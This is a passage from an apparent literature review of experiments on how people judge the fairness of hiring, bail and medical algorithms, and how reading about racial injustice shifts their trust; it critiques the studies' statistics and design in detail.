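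White participants became more critical when they learned how the bias gets into the scores. The researchers had expected the explanations to lower ratings of fairness and trust, but had not predicted that this would happen mainly among white participants. They also made many comparisons, a few of which would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. The fall in trust is large enough to be worth testing separately.

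### Changing or banning the algorithm

Participants also said how far they agreed that the company should change the way the algorithm calculates scores, and that the algorithm should not be scoring applicants at all. The average was 1.95 for changing it and 1.34 for not using it. The paragraphs on injustice had no significant overall effect on either answer, but again the two groups reacted differently:

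| | Change in the disadvantaged group (95% interval) | Change among white participants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring process should be changed | −0.145 (−0.42 to 0.13) | 0.280 (0.02 to 0.54) |
| The algorithm should not be scoring applicants | −0.352 (−0.68 to −0.02) | 0.308 (−0.01 to 0.63) |

In their main text, Lima and colleagues give larger figures for white participants, 0.425 for changing the algorithm and 0.660 for not using it. The tables in Appendix C show that these are interaction effects, which measure the difference between the two groups' reactions. The smaller figures above are white participants' own shifts.

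The question about not using the algorithm comes closest to measuring scepticism about computation, since people who want the scoring process changed may be asking for the kind of technical repair that critics distrust. White participants' support for changing the scoring process and for not using the algorithm rose by similar amounts, so there is no sign that reading about injustice shifted their preference from repairing the algorithm to abandoning it.

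When the researchers accounted for participants' ratings of fairness and trust, the groups' reactions to these two questions no longer differed significantly. They take this to mean that the paragraphs changed views of fairness and trust, which in turn changed views about what to do with the algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary fairness or trust separately, so it can't confirm that order.

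Among people who had not read about injustice, the warning that the algorithm repeats past bias also raised agreement that the algorithm should not be scoring applicants. The increase was 0.492 (0.08 to 0.90). The main text does not mention this effect and reports no significant effects of the explanations on these questions.

The paragraphs on injustice may also have changed whom participants blamed. Among people who read neither the note nor the warning, blame for the company using the algorithm rose from 4.85 to 5.28 on a 1-to-7 scale, while blame for the algorithm did not change significantly. People can therefore become more critical of a company without rating its algorithm any lower. Kasirzadeh would probably consider that progress, since she wants people to look beyond the algorithm to the institutions around it.

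### Why the groups may have reacted differently

Lima and colleagues offer four explanations, but their data provide only partial evidence on each. One is that the paragraphs taught white participants about racial injustice or reminded them of it. The researchers doubt that participants learned much, because belief in racial injustice in hiring did not rise significantly. It was already high, averaging 1.91 on the scale from −3 to 3.

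But the evidence against the idea that the description worked by teaching people about injustice is weaker than it looks. Belief rose by 0.235 among white participants (interval from about 0 to 0.47), though by only 0.01 in the disadvantaged group. A reminder could also work without changing beliefs, by drawing white participants' attention to an injustice that the other participants think about anyway. The experiment did not measure attention, so it can't confirm this.

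Another explanation is that reading about biased employers made the algorithm look better by comparison. This fits the disadvantaged group's reaction well, and the researchers cite earlier studies in which reminders of human bias increased support for algorithms. The questionnaire also encouraged the comparison, because before rating fairness every participant had to say whether the algorithm could reduce human bias and how similar its scores were to those of a typical human resources manager.

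Participants who made this comparison reasoned much as Kleinberg and colleagues do when they compare an algorithm with the people it replaces. However, nothing in the scenario suggests that this algorithm is less biased than the company's recruiters, and participants who read the note knew that the algorithm had learned from those recruiters.

Lima and colleagues asked participants whether humans or algorithms are more biased in hiring, a question that could test this explanation directly. People who had read neither the note nor the warning gave an average answer of 5.3, where 4 means equally biased and 7 means that humans are definitely more biased. But the researchers report only how the note and the warning affected the answers, not how the paragraphs on injustice did, although anyone with their data could calculate this. The nearest published result is for the algorithm's perceived objectivity,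 which rose by 0.17 in the disadvantaged group, well within the range of chance.

A third possibility is that the two groups hold different folk theories, the informal ideas people use to make sense of algorithms. After reading about injustice, the disadvantaged group may have seen the algorithm as a rational alternative to people, while white participants may have seen it as exploitative. White participants did rate it 0.33 points less objective, but this is weak evidence that they saw it as exploitative, because many other ideas about algorithms would also lower the rating. The researchers asked participants to describe in their own words how screening algorithms work. The answers could show what theories participants held, but the paper does not analyse them.

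The remaining explanation, that the groups started with different beliefs about injustice, does not account for why the same paragraphs moved them in opposite directions. White participants did believe in injustice less strongly, and people with stronger beliefs generally judged the algorithm more unfair, which helps explain why people rate it differently. But after the researchers adjusted for these beliefs and for politics, white participants' ratings of distributive fairness were only 0.065 lower than the disadvantaged group's without the paragraphs and 0.575 lower with them.

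The researchers also draw on a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt, who argue that people make moral judgements by comparing a case with a mental template of someone harming a vulnerable victim. After reading the paragraphs, white participants may have noticed the victims of discrimination more, while participants from the disadvantaged group noticed the human culprits more. If so, blame for the company should have risen more in the disadvantaged group. The published analysis of blame does not separate participants by race.

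### How reliable the difference is

The "disadvantaged" label covers people in very different positions. Of the 344 participants in this group, 127 were Black, 123 were Asian, 39 were of mixed race, and 55 gave another race or none. The algorithm discriminates against Black applicants, so it would be especially surprising if Black participants came to see it as fairer.

When Lima and colleagues split the group, they found that ratings of distributive fairness rose by similar amounts in its two largest parts, 0.31 among Black participants and 0.30 among Asian participants. However, the interval for Black participants includes zero (−0.21 to 0.83). Black participants did react significantly differently from white participants on procedural and interpersonal fairness, but the experiment doesn't establish that Black participants themselves became more favourable to the algorithm.

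White participants who read about injustice were also 0.30 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. To check whether the text had led people to present themselves as more liberal, the researchers asked 569 of the participants about their politics again a month later. Most gave the same answer, and those who changed it had, if anything, called themselves more conservative in the main study than they did a month later. The imbalance was therefore probably an accident of random assignment.

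Lima and colleagues do not expect this accident to affect their findings, partly because their analysis accounts for race. That does not solve the problem, because the imbalance is among white participants. The analysis that adjusts for politics and beliefs is more reassuring. Its adjustment shrinks the interaction for distributive fairness from −0.657 to −0.510, and the interactions for the other ratings by 19% to 28%. The imbalance may therefore account for some of the difference between the groups, but probably not most of it.

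Another limitation is that the ratings had little room to fall. They averaged between −1.28 and −1.41 across the whole sample, and anyone who already gave the algorithm −3 could not rate it any lower. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the effects look smaller. The lack of room could hide a rise in criticism, especially in the disadvantaged group, but could not cause that group's ratings to go up. Scenarios with less obviously biased algorithms would leave more room, and the researchers used some in their later experiments.

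The sample was also small for effects of this size. The researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.75 points on these scales, between two of the six groups. The changes they found were at most about half that size. Pooling the groups helps, but statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large, so the real difference between white and other participants may well be smaller than the published one.

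Interactions are usually even harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* shows that, with groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. In this experiment, the standard errors for distributive fairness are about 0.11 for the average effect and 0.225 for the interaction.

The number 16 in the post's title also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which isn't true when two groups move in opposite directions and the average is close to zero. According to Data Colada, a study needs only 30% to 50% more participants per group to detect an effect that reverses, but at least twice as many to detect one that merely disappears. Sample size is therefore a weaker objection to this interaction than to most.

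The rise in the disadvantaged group's ratings depends more on the choice of statistical method. The main analysis treats the step from −3 to −2 as equal to the step from 0 to 1. As a check, the researchers also ran an analysis that used only the order of the ratings. In that analysis, the two groups' reactions still differed significantly on all three kinds of fairness but no longer on trust, and none of the disadvantaged group's rises was significant. The evidence that the groups reacted differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that one of them became more positive. The agreement between the four ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who gave one high rating tended to give others.

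Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Lima and colleagues reply that this should have made everyone more critical, not only white participants. But white people may feel more pressure than others to condemn racism after reading that they benefit from it, so the reply does not rule out this explanation for white participants' increased criticism.

The researchers do not mention preregistration, which means filing a dated plan of the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Preregistration is particularly useful for interactions, because a team that finds no average effect could otherwise split its sample by age, sex, income or politics until it found an effect in some group. That is unlikely to have happened here, since the researchers built the comparison by race into their recruitment. Still, readers have no advance record of the decision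 to combine all participants who were not white, and the direction of the result surprised the researchers. They have put their data and code online and call for a replication that balances participants by politics as well as race. The replication would also need many more than 127 Black participants to show how people disadvantaged by this algorithm respond.

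## Second experiment: fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

The hiring algorithm in the first experiment was so plainly biased that its ratings had little room to fall. In their second paper, a preprint from May 2025, Lima and colleagues compared several kinds of algorithm, including one that favours marginalised groups. They ran the study twice, with 598 US participants judging hiring algorithms and 595 judging bail algorithms. The kind of algorithm made a large difference to the ratings but, as in the first experiment, reading about injustice made no significant difference on average.

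### Four algorithms and three contexts

Every participant read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions. The hiring algorithm scores candidates on their CVs and cover letters and recommends whom to interview. The bail algorithm uses defendants' charges and criminal records to estimate their risk of reoffending within two years, and recommends whom to release. Most participants then read one more paragraph, chosen at random, about what the algorithm does:

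- The affirmative algorithm favours people from historically marginalised groups over similar people from other groups.
- The discriminatory algorithm favours people from historically privileged groups in the same way.
- The fair algorithm is equally likely to recommend similar people, whatever their group.

A control group read nothing about the algorithm's effects.

"Fair" here means only that the algorithm treats people with similar qualifications or criminal records alike, which would not satisfy structural critics.

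The researchers also varied what participants did before reading about the algorithm. Some read two paragraphs about a history of discrimination in hiring or bail, then rated how fair such decisions are in their country. Others only rated the decisions, and the rest did neither. The four algorithms and three contexts made twelve versions (a 4×3 design), and about 50 people read each version in each study.

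None of the texts named a marginalised group, whereas the first experiment had named Black and white applicants. The researchers wanted to find out which groups people would think of, and to avoid defensive reactions from people in privileged groups.

Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3, so all four scales span six points.

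### Large effects of the algorithm and small effects of the context

People strongly preferred the fair algorithm. The table shows how far the average rating of each algorithm was above or below the control group's.

| | Fair | Affirmative | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, fairness | +0.67 | −0.55 | −1.44 |
| Hiring, support | +0.59 | −0.34 | −1.43 |
| Bail, fairness | +1.14 | −0.85 | −1.09 |
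| Bail, support | +0.81 | −0.90 | −1.27 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the −0.34. In hiring, participants rated the affirmative algorithm well above the discriminatory one. In bail, the two did not differ significantly on any of the four ratings.

To measure how much the kind of algorithm mattered, Lima and colleagues used partial eta squared. For the fairness of hiring algorithms, it is

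$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{type}}}{SS_{\text{type}}+SS_{\text{residual}}} = \frac{360.09}{360.09+1541.39} \approx 0.19$$

The sum of squares $SS_{\text{type}}$ grows with the distance between the averages for the four algorithms, and $SS_{\text{residual}}$ grows with the spread of ratings among people who read the same version. A value of 0.19 means that the kind of algorithm accounts for about 19% of the variation in ratings, leaving aside variation due to context. The values range from 0.14 to 0.24 across the two studies and four ratings, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The same calculation for context gives less than 0.002 for ratings of the fairness of hiring algorithms.

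The test statistic $F$ compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary differences between people in the same condition. It tends to be around 1 when the conditions have no effect. For the algorithm's type it was between 32 and 61. For context it was much lower:

| Effect of context | Hiring, $F$ | Hiring, P value | Bail, $F$ | Bail, P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
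| Trust | 2.21 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Objectivity | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Support | 1.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.23 |

The researchers also tested whether context affected some algorithms more than others. This interaction was not significant for any rating in either study, with P values from 0.31 to 0.86.

### Disagreement over affirmative algorithms

In the hiring study, participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. More liberal participants rated the discriminatory algorithm more harshly, and they trusted and supported the affirmative one more. Politics made no significant difference to ratings of the fair algorithm. In the bail study, race mattered more. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did and supported it 0.94 points more. The two groups did not differ significantly in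 their ratings of any other bail algorithm.

Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals and racial minorities rate affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, while conservatives and white people rate them as negatively as discriminatory ones. The tables in their appendix support only the second half of this. They give the average gaps between algorithms and how those gaps vary with politics or race, which is enough to estimate how fair each group thought the affirmative algorithm was compared with the other two:

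| | Affirmative compared with fair | Affirmative compared with discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, most conservative participants | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Hiring, most liberal participants | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| Bail, white participants | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Bail, other participants | −1.4 | +1.1 |

These estimates are approximate, and those for hiring assume that ratings change linearly with politics. But the gaps in the left-hand column are too large for rounding or chance to explain. Even the most liberal participants rated the affirmative hiring algorithm more than a point less fair than the fair one. The groups mainly disagreed about whether favouring marginalised people is any better than favouring privileged people.

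The researchers suggest that opinions on bail divided along racial lines because race is especially prominent in American debates about criminal justice, while debates about hiring also concern gender and sexual orientation. They also point out that candidates compete for a job, which may make it easier to accept giving some of them priority. A defendant's release takes nothing from other defendants, but it can put the public at risk. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations. For trust and objectivity, the racial gap over affirmative algorithms was clearly larger in bail than in hiring. For support, the gap was 0.94 points in bail and 0.49 in hiring, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

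### Whom participants considered marginalised

After the ratings, participants wrote down which groups they considered historically marginalised in their country, and one of the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Across both studies, 81.6% of participants named racial minorities, 23.1% named women or men, 15.6% named people on low incomes and 12.8% named LGBTQ+ people. The setting influenced the answers. About 31% named women or men in the hiring study, compared with 15% in the bail study, while 10% named people on low incomes in the hiring study, compared with 21% in the bail study.

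Liberals named more groups, and each step towards the liberal end of the political scale multiplied the odds of naming racial minorities by about 1.6 in the hiring study and 1.5 in the bail study. White participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities in the bail study, but not in the hiring study.

Lima and colleagues think these beliefs explain the disagreement over affirmative algorithms, because people who see more groups as vulnerable should be readier to help them. This fits most of the results. Liberals in the hiring study and racial minorities in the bail study were both more likely to name racial minorities as vulnerable and more favourable to affirmative algorithms. But liberals also named more groups in the bail study, where politics had no significant link with ratings of the affirmative algorithm. Lima and colleagues do not report whether the people who named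 more groups also rated affirmative algorithms higher, which would be a more direct test.

Beliefs about who is marginalised can't be the whole explanation. More than four in five participants named racial minorities, but the average participant thought an affirmative algorithm less fair than one whose effects they knew nothing about. Many people apparently accept that a group has suffered discrimination without wanting an algorithm to give it priority.

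### When equal treatment has a visible cost

The fair algorithm in these scenarios had no stated drawback. Opinion differs when people learn that equal treatment would leave one group worse off. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 US adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and sex but made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. The "equal impact" algorithm removed this difference in mistakes but was less accurate overall.

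Participants chose equal impact in 53.5% of cases. The probability was 65% when this choice lowered accuracy by five percentage points and 39% when it lowered accuracy by twenty. Participants were also more likely to choose equal impact when equal treatment would leave a larger gap. The probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats and 33% for Republicans, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for white participants.

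A follow-up with 594 people used concrete numbers. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. Although equal impact tripled the rate for qualified men, people in this version chose it with a probability of 73%, averaged over several levels of lost accuracy. When the gap between men and women under equal treatment was only 4 percentage points, the probability was 29%.

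Equal impact is less ambitious than an affirmative algorithm, because it closes a gap in errors without otherwise favouring anyone. Still, the results of Mourali and colleagues give reason to doubt that the preference for fair algorithms is a general objection to adjusting for group differences. Earlier work on loans by Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) also found some support for the principle of affirmative action, although people tended to prefer a definition called calibrated fairness.

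People also seem comfortable with using race to make predictions more accurate. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,750 US adults, weighted to represent the population. In it, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. The racial pattern was the reverse of the one for bail. About 29% of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted doctors to leave race out, compared with 17% of white respondents. Respondents were also more uncomfortable with a cancer-risk algorithm that used income (39.3%) or postcode (22.3%) than with one that used race (8.8%). The public may therefore not find measuring the places where people live, as Tang and colleagues propose, more acceptable than using race.

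Explanation also made a difference in the same survey, where 31.3% were uncomfortable with doctors using race without asking, but only 8.3% were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why it was used. The scenarios gave no such explanation for the affirmative algorithm. Participants read that it "was found to be prioritizing" marginalised groups, which could equally describe a malfunction or a policy. An employer who explained that past recruiters had underrated these candidates might get a better response.

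Lima and colleagues similarly suggest that designers could present affirmative algorithms in terms of justice instead of group preference, and that stories of personal experience might persuade people better than general statements. Critics who worry about ethics washing would want these explanations to be accurate as well as appealing.

### What the null result can rule out

With about 200 people in each context condition, the published sums of squares imply that average fairness ratings differed by at most about 0.16 points between any two contexts in either study. For trust and support in hiring, the maximum is about 0.33 points. The margin of error for the difference between two contexts is about 0.3 points either way. So reading about injustice probably didn't lower the average fairness rating by more than half a point, but it could have lowered it by a quarter of a point.

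The evidence for any one algorithm is much weaker, because only about 50 people read each version. The margin of error for the effect of context on the affirmative algorithm alone is about 0.64 points. If reading about injustice raised that algorithm's fairness rating by half a point, a direct comparison of two groups of that size would be significant only about a third of the time. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with a partial eta squared of 0.04, which they describe as small to medium. Context may have had smaller effects than that.

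The bail paragraphs persuaded people more than the hiring paragraphs did. Participants who read the bail paragraphs rated bail decisions about half a point less fair on all four measures of fairness than participants who had not read them. They accepted at least some of the message about the courts but did not apply it to the algorithm, which is the paper's best evidence against the predictive claim. The hiring paragraphs lowered ratings on only one of the four measures, procedural fairness, by 0.29 points, so the null result for hiring algorithms may be partly due to a weak text.

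Recruitment was also less rigorous in the hiring study. The researchers began with two context conditions and found that asking people about fairness made no significant difference. They suspected that the prompt was too simple, and a week later recruited a separate group to read paragraphs about injustice. They therefore did not assign people to this condition at random, and the later group may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. In the bail study the researchers recruited everyone at the same time and again found no significant effect, which makes this worry less serious.

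Opposite reactions could also have cancelled each other out, as they did in the first experiment by Lima and colleagues. Dolan (2025), in *Diversity initiatives trigger pro-White hiring bias in conservatives, study reveals*, reports research on human recruiters in which diversity messages led conservatives to favour white candidates and liberals to favour Black ones. The second paper does not report whether the effect of context depended on participants' race or politics. Its data are public, so others could check, but the sample is small for this purpose, with only 172 Black participants out of 1,193, or about seven for each version in each study.

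Race and politics may also matter in combination. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on court decisions with 7,651 participants. People thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than decisions by a human, but this gap disappeared when a human made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human hardly reviewed it. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The algorithms in the scenarios by Lima and colleagues also only made recommendations, so their participants might have been more critical of algorithms that decided alone.

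Both samples came from Prolific and consisted entirely of US residents. They leaned slightly liberal, and about two-thirds of participants were white. Attitudes may differ in countries with other laws and traditions of affirmative action. The marginalised groups were also unnamed, so participants who read the same sentence could have imagined different beneficiaries.

### Two predictions and one result

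Lima and colleagues expected participants who thought about injustice to rate affirmative algorithms more positively, and expected the largest rise among those who also read about it. Yet their discussion sets the null result against the critics' supposed expectation of more scepticism about computational solutions. An affirmative algorithm is itself a computational solution, so this expectation and the researchers' hypothesis point in different directions. The possible results would have had different implications for each:

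| Effect of reading about injustice | Researchers' hypothesis | Forecast of more criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative algorithm rated higher, others unchanged | Supported | Contradicted |
| All algorithms rated lower | Contradicted | Supported |
| Affirmative algorithm rated higher, fair algorithm lower | Supported | Supported for the fair algorithm only |
| No change in any rating | Contradicted | Contradicted |

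An effect of exactly zero would therefore contradict both predictions, but these studies do not test them equally well. The prediction that people will become more critical of algorithms in general concerns the average over all four types, which the studies measured fairly precisely. The researchers' own hypothesis concerns the affirmative algorithm, for which they had a quarter of the data, so the null result is better evidence against the prediction they attribute to the critics than against their own hypothesis.

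However, few of the critics hold such a general view, as Green's different verdicts on bail scores and record-clearing algorithms show. Lin and Chen's paper shows how the two ideas can fit together. Lima and colleagues cite it both as a basis for their hypothesis and as a work that their result supposedly contradicts. A reader persuaded by Lin and Chen's paper might reasonably become more critical of an algorithm that ignores past injustice and more favourable to one that tries to repair it.

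The studies were least able to detect that selective change, the third possibility in the table. It is measured by how far context narrows the gap between the ratings of the fair and affirmative algorithms. The margin of error for that narrowing is about 0.9 points, and the whole gap in hiring was only 1.2 points, so reading about injustice could have halved the gap without producing a significant result.

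The paragraphs also gave participants little reason to change their minds about the fair algorithm. They described employers and courts that treated groups differently, which the fair algorithm does not do, but didn't mention the unequal schools and policing behind people's qualifications and criminal records. Such information can change opinions about hiring. According to *When hiring a candidate, knowing about socioeconomic disparities impacts fairness perceptions*, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to consider merit-based hiring unfair after learning about the effects of socio-economic disparities.

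As in the first experiment, no scenario presented an algorithm as a remedy for injustice. The questionnaire did ask participants how fair hiring or bail decisions would be if their country used the algorithm, but Lima and colleagues left the answers out of the paper for lack of space. Comparing these answers across the three contexts would show whether learning about injustice made people doubt that an algorithm could make these decisions fairer.

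## Other evidence on how awareness of injustice affects trust in algorithms

Lima and colleagues asked people to rate an algorithm by itself. Other researchers have asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human, and reminding them of inequality has tended to make them more likely to choose the algorithm. A choice between two options can shift for several reasons, and people could choose the algorithm more often even while thinking worse of algorithms. These results are therefore not necessarily stronger evidence against the predictive claim than a null result would be.

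### Choosing between a doctor and an algorithm

The main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals, both low on supplies. At one hospital a doctor decided which patients had priority, and at the other an algorithm did. About half the participants, chosen at random, first read a short text about the pandemic's unequal effects.

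| Participants | What the text described | Preference for the algorithm without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,060 Black and white US adults | High death rates among Black people in Chicago, and evidence that white doctors under-diagnose Black patients | 2.04 | 2.77 |
| 416 students in Singapore | Infections among low-paid migrant workers in crowded dormitories | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 483 Black and white US adults | The same as in the first study | 2.03 | 2.39 |
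| 860 US adults | Death rates three times as high for Black, Latino and Indigenous people as for white people | 18.8% chose it | 26.0% chose it |

The first three studies measured preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), and the average participant still preferred the doctor. Across these studies, the text raised preference for the algorithm by 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.78.

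In the first study, Black participants' preference for the algorithm rose from 2.02 to 3.09, and white participants' rose from 2.06 to 2.40. In the two later American studies, the rise was also larger among the groups with higher death rates, but not significantly so. In Singapore, preference for the algorithm rose among students who placed themselves low on the social ladder, but not among those who placed themselves high.

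These results come closest to replicating the racial split in Lima and colleagues' first experiment. In both sets of studies, people from disadvantaged groups moved towards the algorithm relative to white participants. But white participants became more critical of the algorithm in Lima and colleagues' experiment, whereas in the hospital studies they moved slightly towards it or did not change significantly.

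The text used in Singapore is especially relevant to the structural critique because it did not mention doctors. It described twelve to twenty men sleeping in one room, on wages of less than a third of the national median. Hospitals could not change those conditions by setting priorities differently, yet students who read about them became more willing to let an algorithm decide. The fourth study's text was two sentences long and gave no cause. So people can become more willing to let an algorithm decide without being told about biased doctors, although some may have assumed that doctors were partly to blame.

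*External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in seven experiments with 961 people. Participants who attributed inequality to external factors preferred algorithmic decisions more strongly, in settings including healthcare and recruitment. Structural injustice is one such factor, so teaching people to blame circumstances instead of individuals could make algorithms more attractive to them. However, external factors also include bad luck and a few corrupt officials, and someone who blames those has not accepted a structural account.

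A weakness of the hospital studies is that Bigman and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly say whether their text had mentioned disparities, including 246 of the 662 students in Singapore. After people are excluded following random assignment, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, although keeping people who did not read the text dilutes any real effect. With everyone included, the results of the first two studies held, but the average effect in the last two was no longer significant (P values of 0.086 and 0.073).

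The scenario also left out what critics consider most important: how the hospital's algorithm worked, what data it had learned from and whether it made the same mistakes as doctors. The studies therefore test how people react to inequality when they know nothing bad about the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues think it plausible that learning about algorithmic bias would make people more averse to algorithms.

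### Being judged by a man, a woman or an algorithm

A person's own risk of discrimination may affect their trust in algorithms more than anything they read. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) let people choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator, and varied only whether the human was a man or a woman.

In their first study, unemployed people could earn a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator judged them more likely than another participant to find work within six months. Of the 76 women in the study, 66% chose the algorithm when the human evaluator was a man and 39% when it was a woman. In the second study, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job, and 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% over a woman. The third study asked 288 women about applying for a new role inside their company. Their average preference for the algorithm, on a scale from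 1 to 7, was 3.52 when the human was a man and 3.02 when it was a woman.

Pethig and Kroenung explain this by "relative algorithmic objectivity", or how objective the algorithm seems compared with the human. In the third study, women rated the algorithm as slightly more objective than a male manager and slightly less objective than a female one. This difference was just short of significance (P = 0.061), so the support for their explanation is weak.

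The evidence that the effect is special to women is also weak. Men were somewhat more likely to choose the algorithm when the human evaluator was a woman. Pethig and Kroenung emphasise that the shift was significant for women and not for men, but judging by their published standard errors, the difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance in all three studies. People may simply be wary of an evaluator of the other sex. In the second study, the researchers also recruited 200 more people after their first sample gave a non-significant result, which makes a false positive more likely.

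Participants in these studies did not read about injustice, so the studies do not test contextual framing. But they suggest that a cue as small as the evaluator's sex can change how attractive the same algorithm looks.

### How a biased human makes a machine look neutral

A preference between a human and an algorithm depends on how someone judges each. Information about biased people can change either judgement or both. Suppose someone rates a human decision-maker 6 out of 10 and an algorithm 4, and then reads about discrimination. The table shows three possible reactions.

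| | Human | Algorithm | Algorithm's lead over the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Trust in the human falls | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust in the human falls, and the algorithm looks better by contrast | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Trust in both falls, but more in the human | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The algorithm becomes more appealing relative to the other option in every case, but in the last row the person has also become more sceptical of it, which fits the predictive claim. The hospital studies measured only which option people preferred, so any of the three reactions could have produced their results.

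Bigman and colleagues found some evidence that trust in the human falls. In their third study, the text lowered Black participants' respect for doctors' authority from 3.34 to 3.05 on a five-point scale, and this drop statistically explained part of their move towards the algorithm. White participants' respect did not change significantly. The researchers consider this evidence limited because only one study measured this respect, and its text mentioned doctors' bias.

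The opposite reactions in Lima and colleagues' first experiment suggest that both a contrast effect and a fall in ratings of the algorithm occur. That experiment measured ratings of the algorithm alone, so the two kinds of study do not contradict each other. After reading about injustice, people could lose some trust in an algorithm and still choose it over a recruiter they now trust even less.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people are less likely to see bias in a decision that produces a racial or gender disparity when an algorithm made it than when a person did. People think that an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies the same rules to everyone, and they take this as a sign of equal treatment. Members of stigmatised groups showed the same pattern.

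Structural critics, such as Green and Viljoen or Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, see the same feature as a defect. An account of prejudiced employers gives readers a reason to want decisions that ignore who people are. It does not explain why ignoring people's circumstances can be unfair, which readers also need to understand to reach the critics' conclusion.

### Weaker outrage at discrimination by algorithms

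People also react less strongly when they know that an algorithm, rather than a person, has discriminated. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, describes a technology company that hires almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gives them low ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm did.

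Among 770 participants, average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist's discrimination and 61 at the algorithm's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings (59 against 75), and this accounted statistically for the gap in outrage. The researchers had enlarged the sample after the first 240 participants gave a non-significant result. This is less worrying because they found the same gap in five further studies, which covered discrimination by race, age and gender. The largest, with a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, found a smaller difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

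An outrage rating of 61 out of 100 is far from indifference, but the gap has practical consequences. In other studies by Bigman and colleagues, participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. Bonezzi and Ostinelli likewise report that failing to see bias in an algorithm's decisions makes people less willing to act against outcomes that may be discriminatory. Both findings support the critics' worry that an algorithm's neutral appearance protects an unjust arrangement. Jago and Laurin (2022) also point out in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* that algorithms can both obscure discrimination and make it more systematic.

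The explanation may also apply to structural injustice. If people are outraged mainly by prejudice, they may be calmer about structural injustice, which often has no prejudiced culprit. A critic who explains that rents or school funding disadvantage people without anyone intending it might then provoke less anger than one who describes a racist recruiter, even though the structural account is the better argument against a computational fix. The outrage studies did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to expect strong reactions to structural explanations.

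Two other findings show how much the setting matters. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI system than from a human. But *Artificial fairness?*, which studied policing, found that participants were as likely to consider a decision unbiased with an algorithm as with a human, and that they saw less bias when the decision turned out well.

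### Who the algorithm harms

In most of these studies, participants judged discrimination against other people. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, varied who was harmed. They asked 604 US participants (442 white people and 162 people of colour) to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine short scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system but got different results, such as a higher interest rate for one of them. Half of the participants, chosen at random, always got the worse result, while for the other half the friend always did.

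Participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7, including how problematic or questionable they found the outcome. The averages below are derived from the published regression results.

| | Trust in the system | Fairness of the outcome | Tendency to question the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour, worse off themselves | 2.49 | 2.83 | 5.36 |
| People of colour, friend worse off | 2.89 | 3.31 | 4.89 |
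| White participants, worse off themselves | 2.84 | 3.14 | 4.69 |
| White participants, friend worse off | 2.57 | 3.09 | 5.37 |

Kim and colleagues describe people of colour and white participants as reacting in opposite ways. People of colour were more critical when the system harmed them, while white participants were more critical when it harmed their friend, except on fairness, where the difference among white participants was negligible.

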